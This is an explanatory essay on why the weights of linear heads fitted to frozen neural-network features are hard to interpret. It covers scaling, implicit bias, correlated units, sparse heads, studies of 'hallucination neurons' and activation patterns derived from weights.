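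It is therefore safer to read a map from the standardised weights, although these also have problems. If a unit varies only slightly, and only because of noise, standardising gives it the same spread as every other unit, so the head can fit that noise as easily as a real signal. A unit that is always zero on the training examples has a standard deviation of zero, so it can't be standardised and has to be left out.

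Rarely active units are harder to judge. If a unit has an activation of 10 on one photograph in a thousand and zero on the rest, its standard deviation is about 0.32, and no photograph has an activation one standard deviation from the mean. On the photograph where the unit is active, its activation is nearly 32 standard deviations above the mean, so even a standardised weight of 0.1 adds about 3.2 to the logit.

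### Weights that keep growing

The size of the weights can also depend on how long the fitting ran. This happens when the features are linearly separable, meaning that some linear head classifies every training example correctly. Suppose a single unit has an activation of 1 on every fish photograph and −1 on every other photograph, and a yes-or-no head has one weight w and no constant. The loss on each photograph is log(1 + e^(−w)), which is 0.31 when w is 1, 0.0067 when w is 5 and 0.000045 when w is 10. Every positive weight gives perfect accuracy, but a larger one always gives a lower loss, so no finite weight is best.

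Gradient descent keeps increasing the weight w, but more and more slowly. The gradient's size is 1/(1 + e^w), or roughly e^(−w) for large w. With a step size of 1, w is therefore about log t after t steps, which is about 6.9 after a thousand steps and 13.8 after a million.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this happens for any linearly separable data. The weights after t steps are

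w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ρ(t) grows much more slowly than log t, if at all. The list ŵ contains the smallest weights, by sum of squares, that give every training example a score of at least 1 in favour of its correct class. These are called the maximum-margin weights, because their direction keeps the closest training examples as far as possible from the boundary between the classes. Soudry and colleagues also proved a version for the softmax loss with several classes, which covers almost all separable data sets.

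The proportions between the weights converge, so a ranking of units has a limit even though the sizes of the weights don't. But this convergence is very slow. The loss falls roughly as 1/t, where t is the number of training steps, while the distance between the weights' current direction and their final one usually falls only as 1/log t. The ranking may therefore still be changing when the loss is already close to zero.

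Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Between 50 and 4,000 passes through the training data, the norm of the last layer's weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) rose from 13.6 to 27.54. The error on validation photographs fell from 12.4 to 8.9 per cent, but the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18, because with larger weights the network assigns higher probabilities to its remaining wrong answers. A researcher who stopped training at the lowest validation loss would therefore get much smaller weights than one who waited for the lowest error. This experiment only illustrates the theorem, because all the layers were being trained. When only the head is retrained, the features are fixed, and the theorem applies directly if they are separable.

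Separable features are common when there are many units. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) notes that if the features have more dimensions than there are training examples, infinitely many directions separate the classes. The 2,048 units at the end of ResNet-50 could typically separate 1,000 photographs even if the labels were random. Sometimes only one class is separable from the rest. For example, a class with five training photographs is usually easy to separate. Without a penalty, its weights keep growing, while the weights of overlapping classes settle at finite values. The rare class may seem to have the most important units in the map as a result.

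The weights also depend on the fitting algorithm. On a small artificial data set, Soudry and colleagues found that Adam and gradient descent both classified every training example correctly but ended with weights in different directions. Two researchers with the same frozen features and perfect training accuracy could therefore rank the units differently if one used Adam and the other used gradient descent.

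Any L2 penalty keeps the weights finite, but their size depends on the strength of the penalty. In the one-unit example, a strength of 0.1 gives a weight of about 1.2, and a strength of 0.001 gives about 4.7. The unit and the photographs are the same in both cases, and both heads classify every photograph correctly.

### Mixing the units

Changing a unit's scale is a special case of a broader change that can alter every weight without altering any prediction. Suppose we replace the list of activations h with Ah, where A is any table of numbers that mixes the units reversibly, and replace the head's weights W with WA⁻¹, where A⁻¹ undoes the mixing. The logits are then WA⁻¹Ah = Wh, as before.

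For example, suppose the fish logit is a + b, where a and b are the activations of two units. Both units have a weight of 1, so they look equally important. If we replace them with s = (a + b)/√2 and d = (a − b)/√2, the same logit is √2 × s. Now s has a weight of about 1.41, and d has a weight of zero and appears to do nothing.

An L2 penalty is the same for both maps, because the squared weights add up to 2 in each. Any rotation of the units (a mixture that preserves lengths) leaves this sum unchanged, so an L2-penalised head makes the same predictions whether it is fitted to the rotated units or the originals. An L1 penalty differs between the maps, because the absolute weights add up to 2 in the original units and about 1.41 in the mixed ones. It favours coordinates in which few weights are needed, but the researcher still has to decide which coordinates to try.

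Any reason to prefer the network's own units has to come from the network, such as the nonlinear function that acts separately on each hidden unit. Even then, a hidden unit may not represent one thing that a person could name.

### Does one unit stand for one concept?

For several years the usual answer was no. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. The best-known example is a unit in the image model Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over several units. If this is right, a map of units can be misleading even when the head is accurate. A head might give the cat-and-car unit a large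 weight for "cat", then give a wheel unit a negative weight to offset the first unit's response to cars. The wheel unit would look like important evidence against cats only because the other unit mixes two concepts.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had helped to establish the earlier view, argued that researchers had misread this evidence. Inception v1 had almost no easily interpretable units in its last layer, but after changes to its architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of them were easy to interpret. His explanation for many apparently mixed units is that a unit first detects one pattern and then comes to detect related ones. One unit in a language model began by detecting "iy", then detected "diy", and later responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". According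 to a news report, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), the cat-and-car unit responds to a V shape that cat faces and cars share.

Cammarata also examined the language model Qwen3-32B, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations as two "poles". About 90 per cent of poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood. These figures come from preliminary audits and, according to the essay, depend on how one counts weak activations and what one regards as a single thing. In the news report, Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay amounts to little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' inner workings.

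*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provided more systematic evidence in November. It studied a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activations in those sub-networks to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. Most neurons had a single or dominant role, although some were polysemantic. A second model, given written descriptions of the neurons, predicted with 95 per cent accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage as opposed to random text.

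These results came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 models and measured how many neurons each had to keep per token to stay within the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number kept rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Explaining a large model's behaviour on one token may therefore require a great many neurons, even if each is easy to describe. Narrower tasks can require far fewer. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 100 neurons control a model's behaviour on a test of subject-verb agreement. It also found that a model's computation can be described about as sparsely with neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders.

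In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" in response to prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and prompts about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Its effect on the output is the same in both cases, although its inputs alone make it seem to mix unrelated subjects. An automated description of the inputs that activate it does not mention John.

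This evidence makes it more reasonable to base a map on single neurons, but it does not fully apply to a retrained head. The head receives a neuron's activation but not the vector that the neuron adds to the model's running total. If the head's classes were "computing" and "religion", the John neuron's activation would be ambiguous, however consistent its role in the model. The head also has only one weight per class for both poles, so a neuron that is positive on ships and negative on recipes cannot count in favour of the same class on both. It also applies the same weight to weak and strong activations, although Cammarata found more loosely related material at weak activations. The language-model results concern hidden neurons, so they lend little support to maps of block outputs.

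In safety tests in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), selected single neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A single neuron can therefore be a useful detector even when combining many units works better.

Directions are not necessarily better coordinates than units. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector, a list of numbers added to a language model's activations to change its behaviour. The same vector steered the model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. If each direction stood for one concept, adding more of the vector should have produced more of the same behaviour. A direction, like a unit, therefore needs testing before anyone names it.

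### Which comparisons survive

The safest comparison is between two classes for the same unit. Adding the same amount to the unit's weight for every class doesn't change the difference between its trout and bus weights, and the unit's scale is the same for both. For a given head, it is therefore meaningful to say that the unit favours trout over bus, or that it favours trout over bus more than over cat. Saying that the unit matters for trout is less definite, because it doesn't specify what trout is being compared with.

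Comparing units for the same class needs more preparation. If w_kc is unit k's weight for class c on the original scale, w̄_k its mean weight over all classes and σ_k its standard deviation, a suitable score is

σ_k(w_kc − w̄_k)

Once the head has been fitted, this score does not change if a unit's weights for all classes shift by the same amount or if the unit's scale changes. To compare two particular classes, the weight for the second class should replace the mean across classes. The score still depends on the class list, the training examples and the chosen units, and correlated units can divide a weight between them in many ways. It ranks units within one head, and its values should not be compared with those from another head.

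For the same reason, weights from heads fitted separately to different layers are not directly comparable. A weight of 4.7 in one layer and 1.2 in another could come from equally informative units with different penalties, as in the one-unit example. Dividing each weight by the layer's total absolute weight, as SPIN does, removes a common factor, but a unit's share also depends on how many other units the layer has. Test accuracy is a better way to compare whole layers. To compare individual units across layers, one can standardise them all and fit a single head to the combined list, so that their weights at least share a loss, penalty and stopping time.

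## Does a short list of units single out the right ones?

A head with ten non-zero weights for a class is much easier to read than one with 2,048, because a person can examine ten units one at a time. But the penalty that makes a head sparse also affects which units keep non-zero weights, and when several units carry nearly the same signal, the selection among them can be almost arbitrary.

### How the penalties choose

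An L1 penalty, which applies to absolute weights, pulls every non-zero weight towards zero equally hard, so a unit drops out if it improves the fit by less than that pull. An L2 penalty, which applies to squared weights, pulls in proportion to the weight, so weights become small but hardly ever reach zero. The elastic net, which Zou and Hastie (2005) introduced in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, uses both penalties.

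The effect is easy to calculate when the units are standardised and uncorrelated and the loss is the squared error. Let b be the weight that a unit would have without a penalty, and let λ₁ and λ₂ be the strengths of the L1 and L2 penalties. The L1 penalty takes λ₁/2 off the size of b, leaving zero if b is smaller than that. The L2 penalty divides b by 1 + λ₂, and the elastic net does both. With λ₁ = 2 and λ₂ = 1, three units would get these weights:

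| No penalty | L1 | L2 | Elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| −1.4 | −0.4 | −0.7 | −0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

Here the elastic net keeps the same units as the L1 penalty and just shrinks their weights further. The two penalties behave differently when units are correlated, as they usually are in a trained network.

### Copies of one signal

Suppose two units respond to fingers in exactly the same way, and the head needs a total weight of 2 on them to recognise fish. The logits depend only on the total, so the loss is the same however the head divides it. The penalty alone decides the split:

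| Weights of the two units | Sum of absolute weights | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1.5 and 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 and −1 | 4 | 10 |

The L2 penalty is lowest when the weights are equal. The L1 penalty is the same for every split in which neither weight is negative, so it doesn't favor a map that shows both units over a map that shows only one. The elastic net adds an L2 penalty to the L1 penalty, so it also gives equal weights. Zou and Hastie proved this for squared error, with any strictly convex penalty in place of L2.

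A detail of the software may settle the tie under L1. The statistician Breheny points out in course notes that a common fitting method, which adjusts one weight at a time, can give different answers depending on the order of the columns in the data. Two researchers could then publish different lists of "fish units" because they numbered the same units differently.

Both kinds of map get worse with more copies. If 100 identical finger units share a total weight of 2, an L2 penalty gives each of them 0.02. A unit that responds to riverbanks and has a weight of 0.1 would rank above every finger unit, although the finger units together have 20 times its weight. Setting any one finger unit to zero would also barely change the fish logit. An L1 penalty could give one finger unit the whole weight of 2 and the other 99 none, and a reader might conclude that those 99 have nothing to do with fish.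 Under either penalty, one could delete any single copy, refit the head and lose almost no accuracy.

Real units are seldom identical, but a similar rule applies to close correlates. Zou and Hastie showed that if the elastic net gives units i and j weights of the same sign, the difference between the weights is at most

(S/λ₂) √(2(1 − ρ))

where ρ is the correlation between the units and S is the sum of the absolute values of the target. The square root is about 0.14 for a correlation of 0.99 and 0.77 for a correlation of 0.7. In a later talk, Zou gave a bound of the same form for any loss with a limited slope, which includes the cross-entropy of a yes-or-no head.

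Because the bound is divided by λ₂, it guarantees little when the L2 part is weak, as it usually is in interpretability work. A common setting gives the L1 part 99 per cent of the mixture, so the penalty is proportional to 0.99 times the sum of absolute weights plus 0.005 times the sum of squared weights. Suppose the second finger unit is a slightly worse copy of the first and needs 3 per cent more weight for the same effect on the logit. If the total effect must equal that of a weight of 2 on the better unit, this elastic net puts a weight of 2 on that unit and drops the worse copy. A pure L2 penalty would give the two units weights of about 1.03 and 1.00. A short list made with an elastic net may therefore omit near copies of the units on it.

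The length of a list can also depend more on the number of examples than on the network. If there are more units than examples, an L1 penalty with squared error selects at most as many units as there are examples. Zou and Hastie noted this problem in genetics, where a study may measure thousands of genes in fewer than 100 samples. A head fitted this way to 2,048 units with 300 photographs can select at most 300 units.

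### Sparse heads on large networks

In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) tested elastic-net heads on ResNet-50 image classifiers and BERT text classifiers. They began with a penalty strong enough to hold every weight at zero and lowered it in 100 steps to a thousandth of its initial strength, starting each fit from the previous solution. The resulting series of heads, from empty to dense, is called the regularisation path. A standard program took nearly 13 hours to compute the path for 50,000 small photographs. The team's own solver took 33 minutes for the same photographs and about six hours for ImageNet, which has over a million.

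Units enter the head at different points as the penalty weakens. Wong and colleagues suggest using the order of entry as another measure of importance, and in the examples they inspected, the units that entered early seemed more closely related to their classes. But the order doesn't help with units that are nearly copies of each other, because once one has entered, the others add little and may enter late or never.

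From each path, the team chose the sparsest head whose validation accuracy was within 5 per cent of the best. They then measured its accuracy twice, first keeping only the k units with the largest absolute weights for each class, then keeping only the remaining units. The table gives the accuracies in per cent. Places-10 contains photographs of ten kinds of scene.

| Task | k | All units, dense | All units, sparse | Top k, dense | Top k, sparse | Rest, dense | Rest, sparse |
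|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 10 | 74.03 | 72.24 | 58.46 | 69.78 | 55.22 | 10.84 |
| Places-10 | 10 | 83.30 | 77.40 | 83.60 | 77.40 | 81.20 | 10.00 |
| Sentiment | 5 | 91.51 | 90.37 | 53.10 | 90.37 | 91.28 | 50.92 |
| Toxic comments | 5 | 83.33 | 82.47 | 55.35 | 82.33 | 57.87 | 50.00 |

Making the head sparse lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than two percentage points, and 20 to 30 units per class were enough for an accurate head. Sparsity also made the largest weights far more informative. When each head was restricted to its own top ten units, the sparse head kept nearly all of its ImageNet accuracy, while the dense head lost almost 16 points.

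The dense sentiment head is an extreme case. With only its top five units, it reached 53.10 per cent accuracy, barely better than guessing, and removing those five left its accuracy almost unchanged. Listing them as the model's "sentiment units" would therefore explain very little of how the head classifies sentiment.

Sparse heads don't always avoid this problem. On severely toxic comments, a sparse head was 67.57 per cent accurate with all its units and 50.00 per cent accurate with only its top five. Half the test set was toxic, so a head that gives every comment the same label would also score exactly 50 per cent. Some of these drops in accuracy may therefore occur because the scores no longer cross the threshold, not because the five units lack information. Refitting the constant term after removing the other units would show which explanation is right.

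### What people can read from a sparse head

Wong and colleagues also tested whether people could predict a head's choices from its units. They used a ResNet-50 trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input, because images generated to activate the units of such networks are easier to recognise. The network's sparse head was 57.65 per cent accurate and used 39 units per class on average.

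There were 2,000 tasks, half for the sparse head and half for the dense one, and five people did each task. Annotators saw generated images for five units that had substantial weights for some class, along with the weights but not the name of the class. They then chose which of three photographs matched best. The right answer was the photograph to which the head gave the highest probability for that class. Annotators were right 63.02 per cent of the time for the sparse head and 35.61 per cent for the dense one, where guessing would give 33.33 per cent. When the right photograph showed something from another class, they were still right 57.33 per cent of the time for the sparse head, so they were doing more than identifying the object.

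Five units are a much larger share of a head that uses 39 units than of one that uses 2,048. The dense head's poor result may therefore come mainly from annotators seeing so little of it rather than from its units being harder to understand. Someone who wants to predict a head's behaviour from a few units still has good reason to prefer a sparse one.

Earlier work had found that Toxic-BERT, one of the toxicity models, treated mentions of identity groups as a sign of toxicity. Wong and colleagues listed the words that most strongly activated each unit. Words for nationalities, religions and sexual identities made up 27 per cent of the words for the units that the sparse head used to detect toxicity, compared with 7.5 per cent for the dense head's ten highest-weighted units. Someone who inspected only those ten units could easily have missed the bias.

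A second model, Debiased-BERT, had received training meant to remove the bias. Identity words no longer appeared as evidence of toxicity in its sparse head, but they made up 43 per cent of the words for units that counted against toxicity. The researchers tested this by adding the word "christianity" to the end of toxic comments that the sparse head had classified correctly. The sparse head then classified 74.4 per cent of them as non-toxic, and the model's original head did the same for 62.2 per cent. The effect suggested by the list of units was therefore present in the original model too, though this test does not settle whether a sparse head generally explains the model it came from.

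### Making the network fit the list

Later researchers have often changed the network to suit a sparse head. In *Take 5*, Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023) built image classifiers that use only 5 of 50 units for each class and keep 97 to 100 per cent of the accuracy of a baseline with 2,048 units. According to *Q-SENN* (2023), which develops the approach further, the method fits a sparse head with the solver from Wong and colleagues, fixes that head, and then retrains the rest of the network so that the units adapt to it. The resulting map from units to classes describes a network that was partly made to match it, so it can't explain the original network.

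*Insights on Galaxy Evolution from Interpretable Sparse Feature Networks* (2025) builds sparsity in from the start by training a network to learn a small set of active features for each galaxy image. The paper contrasts this with fitting a sparse autoencoder to an already trained network.

*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) fits its sparse head to scores for individual concepts instead of to units. It uses the same solver and the same 99 per cent L1 mixture, and adjusts the penalty's strength until the head reaches a chosen sparsity. Choosing the sparsity makes heads easy to compare, but it also means that a head with ten concepts per class isn't evidence that the network uses ten concepts to distinguish the class.

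### Enough units or the only units

A list of units is sufficient if a head that receives only those units predicts nearly as well as one that receives the whole layer. Calling them *the* units for a class is a much stronger claim, because it implies that no other list would be sufficient.

In the dense Places-10 head, the top ten units for each class gave 83.60 per cent accuracy and all the others together gave 81.20. Both groups were therefore sufficient, even though they had no units in common for any class. The sparse head for the same task fell to chance without its top ten units, but only because it had put almost no weight on the others. Those ten units are necessary to the sparse head, but the rest of the layer may still contain the information needed for the task.

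*Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* found the same thing when it compared ranking methods on grammatical categories in BERT. The top neurons chosen by the L1 penalty and the elastic net overlapped by up to 64 per cent, while those chosen by the L2 penalty overlapped with any other method's by at most 29 per cent. Yet a classifier given only 30 neurons was 95 per cent accurate with the L2 list and 93 per cent accurate with the L1 list. Thirty random neurons gave 81 per cent, and 100 random neurons gave 92 per cent. Lists with few neurons in common can therefore perform almost equally well, and a long enough random list can come close to both. Neurons were hardest to rank in the last layer, which the paper attributes to strong correlations between them.

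### Are there hallucination neurons?

The distinction has become important in research on hallucination, in which a language model gives a plausible but false answer. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported in *H-Neurons* that less than 0.1 per cent of a model's neurons can reliably predict hallucination. They asked each model each trivia question ten times and kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. They measured each neuron's share of its layer's output while the model produced the answer, fitted an L1-penalised head to these shares, and called the neurons with positive weights H-Neurons.

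On new trivia questions, heads limited to these neurons were 70.1 to 83.6 per cent accurate across six models, compared with 56.1 to 68.4 per cent for heads limited to the same number of random neurons. The lists also worked on biomedical questions and, in most models, on questions about things that don't exist. For Llama-3.1-8B, however, accuracy on questions about things that don't exist was 43.1 per cent, below the 50.6 per cent for random neurons.

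The penalty strength also affected which neurons were selected. Gao and colleagues chose the strength that gave the highest sum of the head's accuracy and the model's accuracy on trivia with the selected neurons suppressed. This is sensible if the aim is to intervene without damaging the model, but it favours lists of neurons that the model can do without, so the neurons were not chosen for predictive accuracy alone.

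Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) re-examined the claim in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, using two 4-billion-parameter models, Gemma 3 and its medical version MedGemma. The heads could still detect hallucinations using four to nine of Gemma's 348,160 neurons, with an AUC of 0.81 on the trivia set TriviaQA, 0.97 on the biomedical set BioASQ and 0.63 on NQ-Open, a set of web search questions.

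The team then applied five diagnostics to find out whether these were the only neurons that would do. Three of them concern a single data set:

- **Correlation:** does a chosen neuron have a correlation above 0.7, positive or negative, with any neuron outside the list?
- **Resampling:** how similar are the lists from five random resamplings of the training examples?
- **Change of penalty:** how many of the chosen neurons are also at the top of a list of the same length made with an L2 penalty?

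The results for Gemma were:

| | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons chosen | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Neurons with a close correlate | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Overlap of resampled lists | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Share also in the L2 list | 10% | 25% | 0% |

The overlap is the number of neurons in both lists divided by the number in either, so two lists of ten that share six neurons score 0.43. Random lists from so many neurons would almost never share even one, so the fitting does repeatedly select some of the same neurons. But it also replaces several neurons in the list whenever the examples change slightly. An L1 penalty behaves this way when it selects among neurons that are near copies of each other. The L2 lists fit that explanation, because an L2 penalty spreads weight across a group of near copies until none of them ranks highly.

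Of the 22 chosen neurons, 19 were closely correlated with another neuron, so the chosen neurons were not the only ones that carried their signal. The figure is harder to interpret without knowing how many randomly chosen neurons would also have a close correlate. With almost 350,000 candidates, perhaps most would. Cavus and colleagues describe their thresholds as practical guidelines with no deeper justification.

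Another check is to compare the lists from different data sets. The TriviaQA and BioASQ lists shared four neurons, and the BioASQ and NQ-Open lists shared none. Even so, a head fitted on NQ-Open reached an AUC of 0.809 on BioASQ. A head fitted on one data set can therefore detect false answers in a subject where a new fit would choose entirely different neurons.

This kind of transfer has limits. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) fitted heads for five models in each of six domains, including law, moral judgement and computer code. The average AUC was 0.783 within a domain but 0.563 when they tested a head on a different one. In one model, a head fitted on code had an AUC of 0.210 on moral questions, so it tended to rank the right answers as more likely to be false. The data sets in the re-examination all consisted of factual questions, which may be why heads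 transferred better there. Vaddi and Vaddi also refitted every head with five random seeds. The resulting lists of units overlapped by 0.467 on average, almost the same as the overlap for Gemma when the trivia questions were resampled.

With slightly longer lists, the choice of neurons hardly matters. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tried to detect false medical answers in four models, using neurons from a single layer. The best heads reached AUCs from 0.767 to 0.863, and heads given 500 random neurons reached 0.763 to 0.859. In every model, the random 500 did better than the entire layer. Carefully chosen neurons had an advantage mainly in lists of fewer than about 50, and the advantage was gone by about 300. This fits the results of Gao and colleagues, whose lists were very short. A very short list has to be well chosen to work, but neurons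 outside it may also carry the signal.

### Suppressing the listed neurons

The remaining diagnostic compares the effect of changing the listed neurons with that of changing random neurons from the same layers. Cavus and colleagues set each group to zero and measured the share of questions that the model answered correctly:

| Model and data | No change | H-Neurons at zero | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
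| Gemma 3, TriviaQA | 0.496 | 0.472 | 0.482 |
| MedGemma, BioASQ | 0.486 | 0.477 | 0.504 |

They conclude that suppressing H-Neurons has a significant effect beyond that of suppressing random neurons. But their significance test compares suppressing H-Neurons with no change, not with suppressing random neurons. On TriviaQA, accuracy fell by 2.4 percentage points with the H-Neurons suppressed and by 1.4 with the random ones suppressed, a one-point difference that the test did not cover. On BioASQ, suppressing the random neurons changed accuracy by 1.8 points, twice as much as suppressing the H-Neurons did, and in the other direction.

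If these neurons caused false answers, suppressing them should have made the model more accurate, but accuracy fell slightly in both cases. The researchers did not test the model's other abilities, and they acknowledge that general damage to the model could explain the result.

Two other teams found no useful effect. When Vaddi and Vaddi set the H-Neurons to zero in three models, the rate of false answers rose by a statistically insignificant 0.19 percentage points. Vankadaru and colleagues found that steering the chosen neurons did not work meaningfully better than steering random ones.

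Gao and colleagues had instead measured compliance. They multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3 and tested how readily the models accepted false premises, followed misleading text, gave up correct answers under pressure and obeyed harmful instructions. Compliance generally rose with the factor, though not steadily in every model. Changing these neurons may therefore affect how compliant a model is without effectively controlling whether its answers are true. There is good evidence that short lists of neurons can detect hallucinations, but much less that those neurons cause them. Switching units off also has general problems that even a clear effect would not resolve.

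### Testing groups of units

One response to unstable lists is to keep only the units that are selected repeatedly. Blicharz and Grunwald kept units selected in at least 80 per cent of their runs. This removes units selected by chance, but it can also remove a real signal. Suppose three units are near copies and every run selects exactly one of them, each about a third of the time. The signal appears in every run, but the final list leaves out all three units because each falls well below 80 per cent.

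To avoid this, one can group strongly correlated units first and count how often a run selects any member of a group. If nearly every run selects from the group, that result is stable and only the choice of unit within the group is arbitrary. One can also delete the selected units from the data and refit the head. If accuracy stays about the same, other units carry enough of the same information, and the list was sufficient but not unique. Keeping the top units and zeroing the rest, as Wong and colleagues did, can't show this without refitting, because the weights on the other units were fitted to work alongside the top ones.

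The same idea would make suppression experiments more informative. Cavus and colleagues propose, but have not yet tried, comparing the effect of suppressing the chosen neurons with that of suppressing neurons strongly correlated with them, instead of random neurons from the same layers. If the effects were the same, they would be a property of the whole correlated group, and there would be no reason to single out the neurons that the L1 penalty happened to pick.

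## Does a large weight mean that a unit carries information about the class?

A head can give a large weight to a unit that carries no information about the class, because the unit may help cancel noise in other units. It can also give a weight of zero to a unit that does carry information. Both can happen with unlimited data and no penalty, so they are separate from the problems of scale and near copies.

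*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) demonstrated this for brain recordings. Neuroscientists often fit a linear classifier that predicts what a person is doing from many recording channels, such as electrodes on the scalp. They may then assume that the channels with the largest weights reflect that activity. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who used these weights to decide where to cut could cut the wrong part of the brain. The argument isn't specific to brains, so it also applies to the units in a frozen layer, which take the place of the recording channels.

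### Weights that cancel noise

Suppose channel 1 records a signal s that depends on the task, plus a distractor d, such as the heartbeat. Channel 2 records only d. Weights of 1 and −1 recover the signal exactly:

(s + d) − d = s

The two weights are equally large, so sorting by absolute weight gives the channels the same rank, even though channel 2 contains none of the signal.

The same thing can happen in a network. For example, a head might give a wheel unit a negative weight for "cat" to offset the cat-and-car unit's response to cars. If the two contributions cancel exactly, a car doesn't change the cat logit.

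### A larger weight on the uninformative unit

In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, the uninformative unit gets the larger weight. The activations of two units follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution in each of two classes. The class means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), and both classes have the same covariance matrix:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 1.02 | −0.30 |
| Unit 2 | −0.30 | 0.15 |

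The entries 1.02 and 0.15 are the units' variances within a class. The entry −0.30 means that when unit 1 is above its class mean, unit 2 tends to be below its own. Unit 2 has the same distribution in both classes, so its activation alone carries no information about the class.

For data like these, the best possible classifier is linear discriminant analysis. If Σ is the covariance matrix and μ₊ and μ₋ are the class means, its weights are

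w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

The difference between the means is (3, 0), and the determinant of Σ is 1.02 × 0.15 − 0.30², or 0.063. The weights are therefore

w = (0.15 × 3, 0.30 × 3) / 0.063 ≈ (7.1, 14.3)

which is proportional to (1, 2). Unit 2 gets twice the weight of unit 1.

To see why, compare the score x₁ + 2x₂ with unit 1 alone. The class means are 3 apart in both cases, because unit 2 adds nothing to the difference. But the variance within a class falls from 1.02 to

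1.02 + 4 × 0.15 − 4 × 0.30 = 0.42

The classes overlap less, and if they are equally common, the error rate falls from 6.9 to 1.0 per cent. In the data that Haufe and colleagues generated, the correlation with the class label was 0.83 for unit 1, 0.04 for unit 2 and 0.92 for the combined score.

Standardising the units reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Over both classes together, unit 1 has a standard deviation of about 1.81 and unit 2 of about 0.39, so the standardised weights are in the ratio 1.81 to 0.77. The excess contribution does better here because it is zero for unit 2, whose mean activation is the same in both classes.

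An L2 penalty also changes the proportions. With squared error as the loss and a penalty of strength λ, the weights are proportional to (0.15 + λ, 0.30):

| λ | Weight of unit 1 : unit 2 | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 2 | 1.0% |
| 0.15 | 1 : 1 | 2.3% |
| 1.35 | 5 : 1 | 5.8% |

As the penalty grows, the weights approach the difference between the class means, and the head cancels less noise. The weights of a heavily penalised head can therefore be a better guide to which units carry information, even though the head classifies less accurately.

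### From weights to activation patterns

Haufe and colleagues derived a formula that converts a head's weights into an activation pattern, which describes how strongly each unit varies with the head's score. Let h be the list of activations, with each unit's overall mean subtracted, and let s = w·h be the score. The pattern is the list a for which

h = a s + ε

where the remainder ε is uncorrelated with s. Multiplying both sides by s and averaging over the examples gives

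E[h s] = a E[s²] + E[ε s] = a Var(s)

Because s is w·h, the left-hand side equals Σ_h w, where Σ_h is the covariance matrix of the activations over all examples. The pattern is therefore

a = Σ_h w / Var(s)

A unit's entry in the pattern is the average rise in its activation when the score rises by one.

In the Gaussian example, the distance between the classes adds 1.5², or 2.25, to the variance of unit 1, which makes it 3.27. With weights of (1, 2), the product Σ_h w is

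(3.27 − 0.60, −0.30 + 0.30) = (2.67, 0)

The variance of the score is also 2.67, so the pattern is (1, 0). It correctly shows that only unit 1 varies with the class.

For a head with several classes, the formula is

A = Σ_h Wᵀ Σ_s⁻¹

where Σ_s is the covariance matrix of the scores. It requires that no score is a linear combination of the others. A softmax head with an L2 penalty violates this condition, because each unit's weights sum to zero over the classes and the logits therefore do too, apart from a constant. One solution is to leave out one class. Another is to compute the pattern for a single difference between logits, such as trout minus bus.

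The formula always gives a pattern, but the pattern describes the head's score rather than the class. If the head extracts the class signal badly, units that reflect the noise left in the score will also appear in the pattern. Haufe and colleagues therefore suggest using the head's accuracy on new data to judge whether the pattern is worth interpreting.

For linear discriminant analysis, multiplying by the covariance matrix undoes the multiplication by its inverse, so the pattern is proportional to μ₊ − μ₋, the difference between the class averages. Calculating this difference doesn't require fitting a classifier, so someone who only wants to know which units vary with a class may not need a head. The equivalence is only approximate for logistic or penalised heads.

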